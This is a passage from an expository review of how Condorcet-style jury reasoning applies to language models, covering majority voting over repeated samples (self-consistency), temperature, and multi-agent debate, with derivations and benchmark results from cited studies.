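The way participants were recruited may partly explain this. Carro and colleagues chose them so that about half began with a mistaken general view of the topic. When right and wrong starting views are equally common, a pull towards the majority helps about as often as it hurts. Everyone in a group had also just read the same debate, so members had little new evidence to offer one another.

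Carro and colleagues report larger gains when they combined individual judgments by vote instead. The accuracy of simple majorities rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent after the debate, and that of votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Much of that gain reflects the low starting points, since the simple majorities ended up no more accurate than the individuals who had talked. Weighting votes by confidence can also reduce accuracy. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith cite Koriat (2012), who found that on questions with two possible answers, the more confident people are often the ones who are wrong.

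## Repeated samples from one model as a jury

A language model keeps no memory between separate runs, unlike a person, who usually remembers their first answer when asked the same question again. A program can therefore ask a model one question forty times and collect forty answers, none of which has influenced another. Self-consistency takes a vote over such answers. They meet Condorcet's requirement that voters not sway one another at least as well as any human jury could, but they all come from the same weights and the same prompt.

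### The algorithm

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The prompt includes a few worked examples, which lead the model to write out its reasoning (a "chain of thought") before it answers. The software then samples several solutions at a temperature above zero, extracts the final answer from each, discards the reasoning, and returns the most frequent answer.

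The method relies on the guess that correct solutions will tend to reach the same answer by different routes, while mistaken ones will tend to reach different answers. Wang and colleagues drew 40 solutions per question. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model rose from 56.5 per cent with greedy decoding to 74.4 per cent. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so the lower figure isn't the accuracy of one random sample. Weighting each answer by the probability the model gave its solution, adjusted for length, produced 74.1 per cent, no better than a plain count.

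### One question and many questions

When the question, prompt and sampling settings are fixed, each sample is an independent draw from the same distribution of answers. The question's success rate, *q*, is the probability that a single sample is right. Liu (2026) adopts this model in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* and notes where it can fail, for example when the serving system reuses hidden state between calls.

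Across many questions, the samples' correctness is correlated because *q* varies. As with jurors who share their evidence, the covariance between two samples equals the variance of the success rate. If μ is the average success rate, then

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

A model with the same success rate on every question has ρ = 0, and the classical theorem applies to it. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question has ρ = 1, and voting can't change its accuracy.

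By the reasoning behind List and Goodin's plurality result, a large enough vote on any one question almost always elects the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. Averaging over all questions, and leaving ties aside, gives

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}A_n=\text{share of questions on which the correct answer is the most likely one}$$

For yes-or-no questions, this is the limit in the competence-sensitive jury theorem.

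How fast the vote settles depends on the margin γ, the gap between the probabilities of the most likely answer and the runner-up. If the model can give *m* different answers, then by a bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), *n* samples fail to elect the most likely answer with probability at most

$$(m-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$$

With ten possible answers and a margin of 0.5, 55 samples are enough to keep the chance that the vote misses the model's most likely answer below 1 per cent. With a margin of 0.15, the bound requires 605 samples. The bound is conservative, so fewer may be enough, but halving the margin roughly quadruples the number needed. The same bound applies when the most likely answer is wrong.

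### An example in which more samples eventually hurt

Suppose a model faces yes-or-no questions and has a success rate of 0.8 on 70 per cent of them and 0.3 on the rest. One sample is right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. The last column of the table gives the jury theorem's prediction for independent voters of competence 0.65.

| Samples | Accuracy where *q* = 0.8 | Accuracy where *q* = 0.3 | Overall accuracy | Independent voters of competence 0.65 |
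|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.692 | 0.718 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.099 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.078 | 0.715 | 0.851 |
| 21 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.707 | 0.923 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.700 | 1 |

The variance of the success rate is 0.0525, so ρ = 0.0525/0.2275, or about 0.23. However many samples the software draws, the effective number of voters stays below 1/ρ, about 4.3. The jury is less accurate than that number suggests, since its best result, 0.716, is slightly below that of three independent voters. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) treat self-consistency as a Condorcet jury and warn that a model's average accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is not its accuracy on each question. Putting the average of 0.65 into the classical formula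 gives 0.851 for eleven samples instead of the correct 0.715.

Accuracy peaks at nine samples because the gains on one kind of question run out sooner than the losses on the other. Close votes, the only ones that two more samples can change, stay common for longer when the success rate is near one half. Going from *n* samples to *n* + 2, the ratio of gains to losses is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.6}{0.3\times0.4}\left(\frac{0.8\times0.2}{0.3\times0.7}\right)^{(n+1)/2}=3.5\times0.762^{(n+1)/2}$$

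The ratio is 2.67 for the step from one sample to three and 1.18 for the step from seven to nine. It drops to 0.90 for the step from nine to eleven, so that step does more harm than good.

The competence-sensitive theorem does not rule out this fall, because the mixture violates the condition that Dietrich and Spiekermann call tendency to competence. A success rate of 0.3 is common in the mixture, but a rate of 0.7 never occurs. In the earlier example of sound and misleading evidence, the success rate on the hard questions was 0.2, and accuracy never fell as voters were added. Raising that rate to 0.3 improves accuracy for every finite number of samples but leaves the limit at 0.70, so accuracy rises above 0.70 and then falls back toward it. The decline therefore comes from questions on which the model's success rate is only moderately below one half.

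### Predicting the curve from a few samples

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) observed this rise and fall in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. On 500 fact-checking questions, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples increased from 2 to 1,000. On one of the hard questions, the model gave the correct answer 34 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 56 per cent of the time. They also derived a formula for the best number of samples for a mixture of two kinds of yes-or-no question. For the example above, the formula gives 9.2, which agrees with the table.

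Real benchmarks contain many success rates, not two, and how accuracy changes with more samples depends on all of them. In a second paper, *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) constructs five models that are each right 75 per cent of the time on a single sample. With more samples, one model's accuracy stays constant, another's falls quickly, a third's dips and then rises above its starting point, a fourth's rises and then falls, and the fifth's rises slowly.

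A test on labelled questions can determine part of the curve. With two samples per question, a researcher can estimate μ and ρ, and Liu's first paper works out what they imply. Three samples are certain to beat one only if questions on which exactly one of the two samples is right are more than twice as common as questions on which both are wrong. In the running example, the proportions are 35 and 17.5 per cent, exactly on the boundary. Given μ and ρ, the accuracy of a three-sample vote must lie between 0.650 and 0.731, but the limit as more samples are added could be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.

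That range is so wide because whether a success rate is just above or just below one half barely affects the accuracy of a small vote but largely determines that of a very large one. Suppose a model is always right on 30 per cent of questions and has a success rate of about one half on the rest. Its μ and ρ are then practically the same as in the example. A large enough vote gets every question right if that rate is just above one half, but only the 30 per cent if it is just below. Liu proves more generally that testing with *J* samples per question determines the accuracy of votes of up to *J* samples, but does not always determine the accuracy of larger votes.

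### Measurements on reasoning models

Many newer models are trained to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, collected at least 80 answers per question from each of 11 such models and used them to estimate the accuracy that voting approaches as the number of answers grows. The table gives results for four of the models on two benchmarks: AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

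| Model | AIME 2025, one sample | AIME 2025, limit | GPQA Diamond, one sample | GPQA Diamond, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.744 | 0.900 | 0.642 | 0.722 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.643 | 0.833 | 0.658 | 0.727 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.627 | 0.767 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.858 | 0.900 | 0.720 | 0.732 |

Accuracy in the limit exceeded one-sample accuracy for every model on every benchmark tested. The size of the gain depends on how many of a model's errors are random, because correct answers can outvote those. On GPQA Diamond, EXAONE-Deep-32B beat GPT-OSS-20B by two percentage points on a single sample but trailed it by three in the limit, so more of GPT-OSS-20B's errors were random. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking gained only about one point on the same benchmark. Its most likely answer was wrong on roughly 27 per cent of the questions, and voting cannot correct those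 errors.

Accuracy can peak and then fall even when its limit is above its starting point, as in the running example. But Komiyama and colleagues plotted the whole curve for GPT-OSS-20B, and accuracy was still improving between 10 and 100 samples on all four of their benchmarks. The later samples mattered on only some questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, stopping as soon as one answer had a clear lead matched the accuracy of a fixed ten samples with an average of three per question, and that of a fixed hundred with an average of about ten.

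When a vote among a model's samples picks a wrong answer, drawing more samples seldom corrects it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 competition problems and took 16 samples for each. The vote was right 78.4 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43 per cent of cases. Ma and Zhang then drew eight more samples and replaced the original answer only if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one. That rarely happened, and seven of the eight never agreed on a different answer.

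The same models did better when they were asked to write programs, which were then run to get the answers. With the same threshold of five out of eight, the programs corrected 2.81 wrong votes per 100 cases and spoiled 0.67 correct ones. With a threshold of six, they corrected 2.59 and spoiled none. The weights were the same, so changing how a model works on a problem can help where repetition does not. The experiment does not establish that running the code was the reason.

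On some tasks, voting over repeated samples barely changes accuracy. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents and compared single calls with votes over three identical calls. Voting changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. The test covered only 30 targets, but the jury theorem's formula predicts small effects for models that seldom vary their answers. On a yes-or-no question, taking three samples instead of one raises the chance of a correct answer by at most 9.6 percentage points, and the gain vanishes as *q*, the chance that a single sample is correct, approaches 0 or 1.

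### Gains and losses behind the average

Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most individual questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models without special training in reasoning. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 0.342 to 0.369 but lowered its accuracy on 56.6 per cent of questions. It raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy from 0.273 to 0.313 but lowered its accuracy on 65.7 per cent of questions.

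The two findings are consistent because the losses are mostly smaller than the gains. A question with a success rate of 0.1 can lose at most 0.1, while one with a success rate of 0.4 can gain 0.6, provided no single wrong answer is more common than the correct one. In Bahuguna's data, a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points.

Whether wrong answers are identical therefore matters as much as how often they occur. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning. The weights are the same in both modes, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. Althoubi drew eight samples per question and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons (two model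 sizes on five benchmarks), for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model on MATH-500.

Reasoning also made the models err less often, which could have distorted the comparison by leaving errors only on unusually hard questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes produced at least two errors. Wrong answers still matched each other more often when the models reasoned, in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

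Concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but they also affected fewer questions. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 0.369 to 0.136 on average. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the single-sample error, with or without reasoning. The absolute gain was three times as large for models without reasoning only because they started with about three times as much error. Weighting votes by various measures of the model's confidence did not beat a plain count in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark after correction for multiple tests.

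### What temperature can change

Raising the temperature makes samples more varied, but variety alone does not change which answer wins a large enough vote. When the answer is a single token, temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 2, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The order stays the same at any positive temperature, so the same answer eventually wins, but a higher temperature narrows its lead and the vote takes more samples to settle.

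Temperature can change which answer wins the vote when several lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. Suppose a model starts a problem with one of four methods. The first has probability 0.4 and leads to answer A, while the other three have probability 0.2 each and all lead to B. At *T* = 1, B gets 60 per cent of the samples and wins. At *T* = 0.5, squaring the probabilities gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so A wins with 57 per cent. Greedy decoding also gives A. Voting over samples at *T* = 1 therefore corrects greedy decoding's error if B is correct, which is the kind of case Wang and colleagues had in mind, but introduces an error if A is correct.

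The evidence on how often this matters is mixed. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025), higher temperatures made single samples less accurate but votes over many samples more accurate, often with the best result near *T* = 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower, as one would expect if higher temperatures shrink the margins. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that the best range also differs between models, and tends to be higher for models whose training data resembles the task. By contrast, *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) reports that temperature rarely changed which answer won the vote.

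These results need not conflict, because temperature changes the final answer only on questions where different lines of reasoning are almost equally likely. If nearly every line of reasoning shares a misconception from training, no temperature will make the correct answer the most likely one. Mixing temperatures within one set of samples also seems to add little. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) found that even the best possible mixture usually gave only modest gains over a single well-chosen temperature. That study counted a question as solved if any sample was right, which rewards variety more than a vote does.

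## A model of debate in which expected accuracy does not rise

Self-consistency keeps a model's answers separate until the vote. If copies of the model instead read one another's answers and revise their own, the vote can improve only if the exchange corrects more wrong majorities than it creates. Choi and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect this from ordinary debate among identical copies. They model each copy's beliefs as something like an urn of coloured balls and prove that its expected accuracy stays the same however long the debate lasts. In their main experiments, a plain vote on the first answers was more accurate on average than any debate they tried.

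### Beliefs as balls in an urn

In the model, each agent has a positive number for every possible answer. To respond, the agent draws a list of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random probabilities that add up to 1, and then draws an answer using that list. Over both steps, the probability of an answer is its number divided by the sum of all the numbers. With two possible answers, an agent with 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one is therefore right with probability 0.6. So is an agent with 30 and 20, but other agents' answers will change its probabilities much less.

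In each round, an agent sees the previous answers of its neighbours (the agents it can observe, including itself). For each answer it sees, it adds 1 to the matching number. Bayes's rule gives exactly this update for an agent estimating how often the group gives each answer, rather than which answer is true.

Suppose five identical agents can all see one another's answers, and each starts with 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one, a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer. If four answer correctly, everyone's numbers become 7 and 3, and that belief rises to 0.7. If only two do, the numbers become 5 and 5, and the belief falls to 0.5. On average three answer correctly, which gives 6 and 4, so the expected belief is still 0.6.

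The general proof is just as short. Let *p* be an agent's belief in the correct answer, *A* the sum of its numbers, *d* its number of neighbours and *C* the number of neighbours who answered correctly. Its new belief is

$$p'=\frac{Ap+C}{A+d}$$

The expected value of *C* is the sum of the neighbours' beliefs in the correct answer. If those beliefs average *p*, that sum is *dp*, and

$$\mathbb{E}[p']=\frac{Ap+dp}{A+d}=p$$

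A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example.

Choi and colleagues point out the link to the Pólya urn, which Berg used to model voters who influence one another. Here the urn starts with three right balls and two wrong ones. In each round, five agents each draw a ball and return it. After all five have drawn, each adds a new ball of the kind they drew. The procedure does not favour right balls, so their average share across many urns stays at 60 per cent.

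### What constant accuracy means for the vote

The theorem is about each agent's chance of being right, which can stay the same while the majority's accuracy changes. Before any debate, the majority of the five agents is right with probability 0.683. After one round, all five share a new belief between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on how many were right at first. Averaged over these possibilities, the majority's accuracy is 0.667, and it falls to 0.662 after a second round.

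One set of answers has influenced all five agents, so their errors are now correlated. The correlation is 0.05 after one round and 0.07 after two, and it approaches 0.12 if the debate continues indefinitely. These figures follow from the model, though Choi and colleagues do not calculate them.

The same correlation helps agents that are usually wrong. If their belief in the correct answer starts at 0.4, one round of debate raises majority accuracy from 0.317 to 0.333. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the theorem in describing it as proof that debate can't beat majority voting in expectation.

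Beliefs in the model never reach 0 or 1, so the agents need not end up agreeing. If we assume, as the paper does not, that a debate ends in unanimity while each agent's accuracy stays at 0.6, then the group is right whenever its members are, which is 60 per cent of the time. A majority of five independent votes would be right 68.3 per cent of the time, so the debate lowers the group's accuracy by 8.3 percentage points even though no member becomes less accurate on average.

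Now suppose that all five agents adopt the initial majority's answer. The final vote has the same result as the first, so the group is right with probability 0.683. Each agent's accuracy has risen from 0.6 to 0.683, so the martingale property no longer holds, but the debate has not improved the group's accuracy. Estornell and Liu show in *Multi-LLM Debate* that similar models or similar responses can produce this outcome.

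| What five agents of accuracy 0.6 do | Each agent's final accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 0.600 | 0.683 |
| Count one another's answers for one round | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Count one another's answers for two rounds | 0.600 | 0.662 |
| Become unanimous with unchanged accuracy | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| All adopt the initial majority | 0.683 | 0.683 |

An experimenter who compared one debating agent with one silent agent would find a gain in the last row, but would have to compare the result with the initial vote to see that the debate was unnecessary.

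### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues made that comparison with five copies of each of two models released in 2024, sampled at temperature 1. In decentralised debate, each copy received all the others' answers. In sparse debate, each received only some of them, and in centralised debate one agent combined the others' responses. The seven benchmarks, with 100 to 300 questions each, covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and judging which of two responses was more helpful or less harmful.

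| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.7205 | 0.6203 |
| Decentralised debate, 2, 3 and 5 rounds | 0.7377, 0.7112, 0.7050 | 0.6929, 0.6788, 0.6761 |
| Sparse debate, 2, 3 and 5 rounds | 0.7330, 0.7218, 0.7160 | 0.6990, 0.6791, 0.6752 |
| Centralised debate, 2, 3 and 5 rounds | 0.6551, 0.6609, 0.6672 | 0.6094, 0.6053, 0.5670 |
| Majority vote without debate | 0.7691 | 0.7242 |

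Voting beat the best form of debate by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The paper's text says debate consistently outperformed a single agent, but six of the nine Qwen averages and three of the nine Llama averages are lower than the single agent's.

Qwen's shortfall comes entirely from arithmetic and GSM8K. On arithmetic, the vote was right 99 per cent of the time and the two-round decentralised debate only 76 per cent. Across the other five benchmarks, that debate averaged 0.703 and the vote 0.691. For Llama, the vote was still ahead on those five, 0.661 to 0.647. The differences were small with larger models, where the vote and the best debate were within half a point of each other for Qwen2.5-32B on two benchmarks and within about one point for three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks.

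Some earlier evidence for debate may result from how software extracted the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues scored GSM8K with an extraction method from earlier research, debate scored higher than voting, 0.753 to 0.670. When they told agents to state the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored higher, 0.940 to 0.887.

To test the martingale itself, they tracked the average accuracy of the five copies from round to round and called the results essentially flat. That is fair for Qwen on medicine, where accuracy stayed at about 0.80 for five rounds, but on formal logic it fell in every round, from 0.494 to 0.405. In a more direct test, they reran the next round of a sparse debate five times and compared the average accuracy after it with the accuracy before it. The two accuracies differed by at most 2.3 points in six comparisons, all on formal logic.

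The tracked averages also seem to leave out the first exchange. In the paper, round 0 refers to the answers given before debate, but the figures begin at round 1, where Qwen's average on arithmetic is 0.54, compared with 0.814 for a single Qwen agent. If the numbering is consistent, reading other agents' answers for the first time lowered accuracy by 27 points, and the model predicts no change there either.

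Even if average accuracy did not change at all during debate, this would be weak evidence for the theorem, which requires expected accuracy to stay constant on each question. For example, five copies might each have a success rate of 0.8 on half the questions and 0.2 on the rest. If all of them adopt the initial majority answer, their accuracy rises to 0.942 on the first half and falls to 0.058 on the second, but the average stays at 0.5.

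Choi and colleagues conclude that "majority vote does essentially all the work". Their experiments support this better than their voting theorem does. With four possible answers and five agents, the theorem applies only if the probability of the correct answer exceeds that of the next most likely answer by more than 0.89, in which case a single agent would rarely be wrong anyway.

### Favouring correct answers

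If neutral updating is the problem, debate should improve when correct answers have more influence than wrong ones. The strongest of Choi and colleagues' interventions locks an agent's answer once it is correct and lets agents with wrong answers keep revising, so the number of correct answers can rise but not fall. With this rule, Qwen's best average accuracy was 0.836, compared with 0.769 for the vote. On arithmetic, however, the locked debates reached at most 0.94, while the vote reached 0.99.

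Applying this rule requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so the result is a bound and not a usable method. Some of the gain may also come from retrying rather than from debate. If an answer key locked in its correct answers, an agent with a success rate of 0.6 that retried without reading anything would be right 84 per cent of the time after one retry and 94 per cent after two.

Two practical versions replace the answer key with the previous round's majority. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority. In the other, an agent copies the majority answer with probability 0.3 and otherwise produces a new one. Both improved on ordinary debate, but their best Qwen average was about 0.763, slightly below the vote. This is roughly as expected, because the more closely agents follow the initial majority, the closer their final vote is to the first one.

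### When agents are not alike

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of its neighbours. Identical copies that all see one another meet this condition, because they start with the same numbers and add the same counts.

The condition can fail even for identical copies if each sees only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, each starting with a weight of 1 on the correct answer and 1 on everything else. If only the first agent answers correctly, it and its two neighbours have a belief of 2/5 in the correct answer after one round, while the agent opposite has 1/5. In the next round, the opposite agent's belief is expected to rise because both its neighbours are at 2/5. Each of those neighbours' beliefs is expected to fall by half as much, so the group's average is not expected to change.

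Differences in competence don't change the average either, unless they are correlated with differences in stubbornness. Suppose one agent has a belief of 0.8 in the correct answer and another has 0.5, and each sees both answers. If the better agent is more stubborn, with numbers that add up to 10 while the weaker agent's add up to 2, their expected beliefs become 0.775 and 0.575, and the average rises from 0.65 to 0.675. If the totals are swapped, the average falls to 0.625. The effect of influence on people estimating calories also depended on this correlation, and their average estimate improved when the more accurate people revised less.

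Zhu and colleagues try to create such differences by having agents state their confidence from 0 to 10. In their version of the model, more confident answers add more to the counts. Suppose an agent starts with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, then sees three right answers, each with weight 1.2, and two wrong ones, each with weight 0.7. Its belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.66, whereas equal weights would leave it unchanged. They prove that expected belief in the right answer rises if more confident answers are more likely to be correct.

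Language models are often confident when wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained them with rewards for accurate answers and well-calibrated confidence. The trained Qwen2.5-7B debaters beat majority voting on all eight test sets, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. However, the majority vote seems to have used the untrained model's answers, so some of the gain may come from better individual answers rather than debate.

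The paper's other proposal samples ten answers and starts the debate with the five that include the most distinct answers. This makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but it can also discard correct votes. If six of the ten answers are correct and the other four include three different wrong answers, the selected five contain at most two correct ones. The proof that diversity helps assumes that success never becomes less likely as the number of distinct answers grows, which is doubtful in such a case. Across the whole MMLU benchmark, the method scored 0.743 with Qwen, lower than the vote's 0.764.

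### When reasons count

The counting model's least realistic premise is that agents respond to a peer's answer but not to the reasoning behind it. A correct proof and a lucky guess each add 1 to the count. Real agents read whole solutions, and the case for debate is that they might find an error in one.

*Learning from Self-Debate* adds this to the model as private critique, extra weight that an agent assigns to answers after examining the arguments. If the critique adds a total weight *m*, of which *b* is expected to go to the correct answer, the expected belief becomes

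$$\mathbb{E}[p']=p+\frac{b-mp}{A+d+m}$$

Expected belief in the correct answer therefore rises only if the critique gives that answer a share of its weight larger than the agent's current belief in it. For the agent with 3 and 2 and five visible answers, a critique of weight 2 leaves expected belief at 0.6 if 60 per cent of that weight goes to the correct answer. At 80 per cent, expected belief rises to 0.633, and at 40 per cent it falls to 0.567. When an agent's belief is 0.9, it rises on average only if the critique gives more than 90 per cent of its weight to the correct answer. The denominator also grows with each round, so a steady advantage in critique brings smaller and smaller gains.

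The same paper tested whether training can provide that advantage. During training, models earned a reward for reaching the known answer to a mathematics problem after reading two of their own earlier solutions. One round of debate among five copies of a trained model then scored 1.7 to 4.9 points higher on average than a vote among the same copies. For models without debate training, the difference was −0.6 to +0.8 points. Like the locking rule, this method needs an answer key, but only for the training problems.

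In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons affect untrained agents. They chose debates in which some initial answers were right and others wrong, and showed an agent either correct or incorrect reasoning. The two were equal in length and had all stated answers removed. In both models and on both benchmarks, agents favoured the correct answer more after seeing the correct reasoning than after seeing the incorrect reasoning.

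This contradicts the premise that only stated answers count. But it does not show that agents favour the truth, because an agent that followed any argument it read, good or bad, would show the same difference. Debate helps only if correct reasoning persuades agents more strongly than incorrect reasoning does.

Zhao and colleagues also split debate's gain over the initial vote into three parts. Let *V* be the share of questions on which the vote is right, *H* the share on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and *U* the share on which no agent is right. If debate gets a fraction *R* of the *H* questions and *I* of the *U* questions right, and spoils a fraction *L* of the *V* questions, then

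$$\text{gain}=HR+UI-VL$$

As an invented example, suppose the vote is right on 70 per cent of questions, only a minority of voters is right on another 12 per cent, and nobody is right on the remaining 18 per cent. If debate corrects the vote on 40 per cent of the questions where only a minority was right and 5 per cent of those nobody got right, but turns 5 per cent of the correct votes into wrong ones, accuracy rises by 2.2 percentage points. If it turns 10 per cent of the correct votes into wrong ones, accuracy falls by 1.3 points. Because correct votes are so common, losing even a small share of them can outweigh a high rate of correction where only a minority was right.

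In their experiments, Qwen2.5-3B did not gain from debate, as the martingale model predicts, but the newer Qwen3-4B did. They also tested debate among near-copies of a model, made by slightly perturbing its weights. A procedure that combined voting with a judge scored 76.5 per cent on the initial answers and 78.5 per cent on the answers after three rounds, so the exchange seems to have added about two points. There was no control in which models reflected on their own answers without debating, so some of that gain could come from the extra attempts.

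### Can one good answer win?

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion from a different model. In that model, as described in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), agents infer a hidden concept behind the responses they read and multiply the evidence from each. Debate can be more accurate than the initial vote if at least one initial response fits the true concept better than any other concept and further conditions hold.

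Suppose two agents answer B, each with an argument that is twice as likely if B is true as if A is true, and a third answers A with an argument that is ten times as likely if A is true as if B is true. Counting the answers favours B by two to one, but multiplying the likelihood ratios favours A by 10/(2 × 2), or 2.5 to one. Yoa and colleagues regard the two theories as compatible, because the martingale describes exchanges in which every answer has equal weight, while Hu and colleagues describe exchanges in which a correct answer stands out.

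Multiplying the evidence from each response is justified only if the responses are independent once the concept is fixed, and those from copies with a shared misconception are not. If three copies repeat one mistaken argument worth two to one, multiplying produces odds of eight to one in its favour. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses a similar formula to explain how debate can entrench such misconceptions. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts a sudden shift to collective bias once agents' conformity passes a threshold. When debate departs from the martingale, expected accuracy can therefore fall as well as rise.

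Yoa and colleagues propose consulting a peer only when a leading agent is uncertain. Their proof that this improves accuracy assumes that the peer is sometimes right, that consulting a correct peer helps, and that the exchange does no harm otherwise. The last assumption is doubtful because an uncertain agent may also be easier to mislead.

Telling debaters to agree may itself be harmful. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analyse two debaters who report to a judge. They prove that seeking consensus can reduce but never increase the information available to an ideal judge, and that it makes the judge less accurate if the disagreements it removes would sometimes have changed the verdict.

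Other replies restrict the theorem's scope. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) limits it to agents with identical inputs and gives its own agents different information. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that it does not cover creative writing, which has no fixed list of answers to count. Placing a task outside the theorem's scope removes the proof that debate is neutral there, but gives no reason to expect an improvement.

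## Measured effects of debate on accuracy and shared errors

The case for debate among language models began with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which reported that debating agents beat single-model baselines on six tasks covering reasoning, factual accuracy and question answering. The baselines included a model that wrote out its reasoning and a model that reflected on its own answer. But debaters can also vote, and each gets several attempts. These advantages over a single model do not depend on debate.

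Revising and voting can raise accuracy substantially without debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger, less common numbers. One copy answering once was right 25.6 per cent of the time, and ten copies were right 58.8 per cent of the time after debating. Ten copies that revised their own answers without seeing each other's, and then voted, reached 61.0 per cent. Ten that read solutions to unrelated problems before revising reached 63.2 per cent.

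Debate scored lower than isolated revision in all six combinations of three models and two benchmarks, although the two gaps for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. However, the set-up put debate at a disadvantage, because agents saw at most about 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, which was often too little for a full solution.

### Accuracy and wrong unanimity

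Batra and colleagues tested three copies each of three newer models with 8 to 10 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) and allowed up to 2,048 tokens per response. They compared debate with the reflection control, in which copies revise alone. Their 2,400 questions are split equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety (for example, whether to refuse a request), and 1,700 of them have a reference answer.

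Unreadable answers were most common in the first round, so scoring them as wrong penalises the initial vote and makes debate appear to improve accuracy by about three points. Batra and colleagues therefore compared accuracy only on questions where every copy gave a readable answer in the first and last rounds, and they left out questions with numerical answers.

| Three copies of each model | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
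|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus initial vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Effective voters, all labelled questions, debate and reflection | 1.07 and 1.31 | 1.07 and 1.62 | 1.07 and 1.27 |
| Effective voters, contested questions, debate and reflection | 1.18 and 2.34 | 1.15 and 1.80 | 1.33 and 2.25 |

Llama's overall gain of half a point over the initial vote could be due to chance. Its accuracy rose from 73.9 to 78.1 per cent on safety questions but fell from 75.7 to 71.6 per cent on knowledge questions. When debate is compared with reflection instead, only Llama gained clearly, mainly because reflection had made it less accurate.

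Wrong unanimity, where all three copies of a model give the same incorrect answer, rose in all three models after debate. Qwen's majority was then wrong on 10.8 per cent of questions, and its copies were unanimously wrong on 9.8 per cent. About 91 per cent of Qwen's majority errors therefore had no dissenting answer to signal a problem, compared with about 86 per cent of Llama's.

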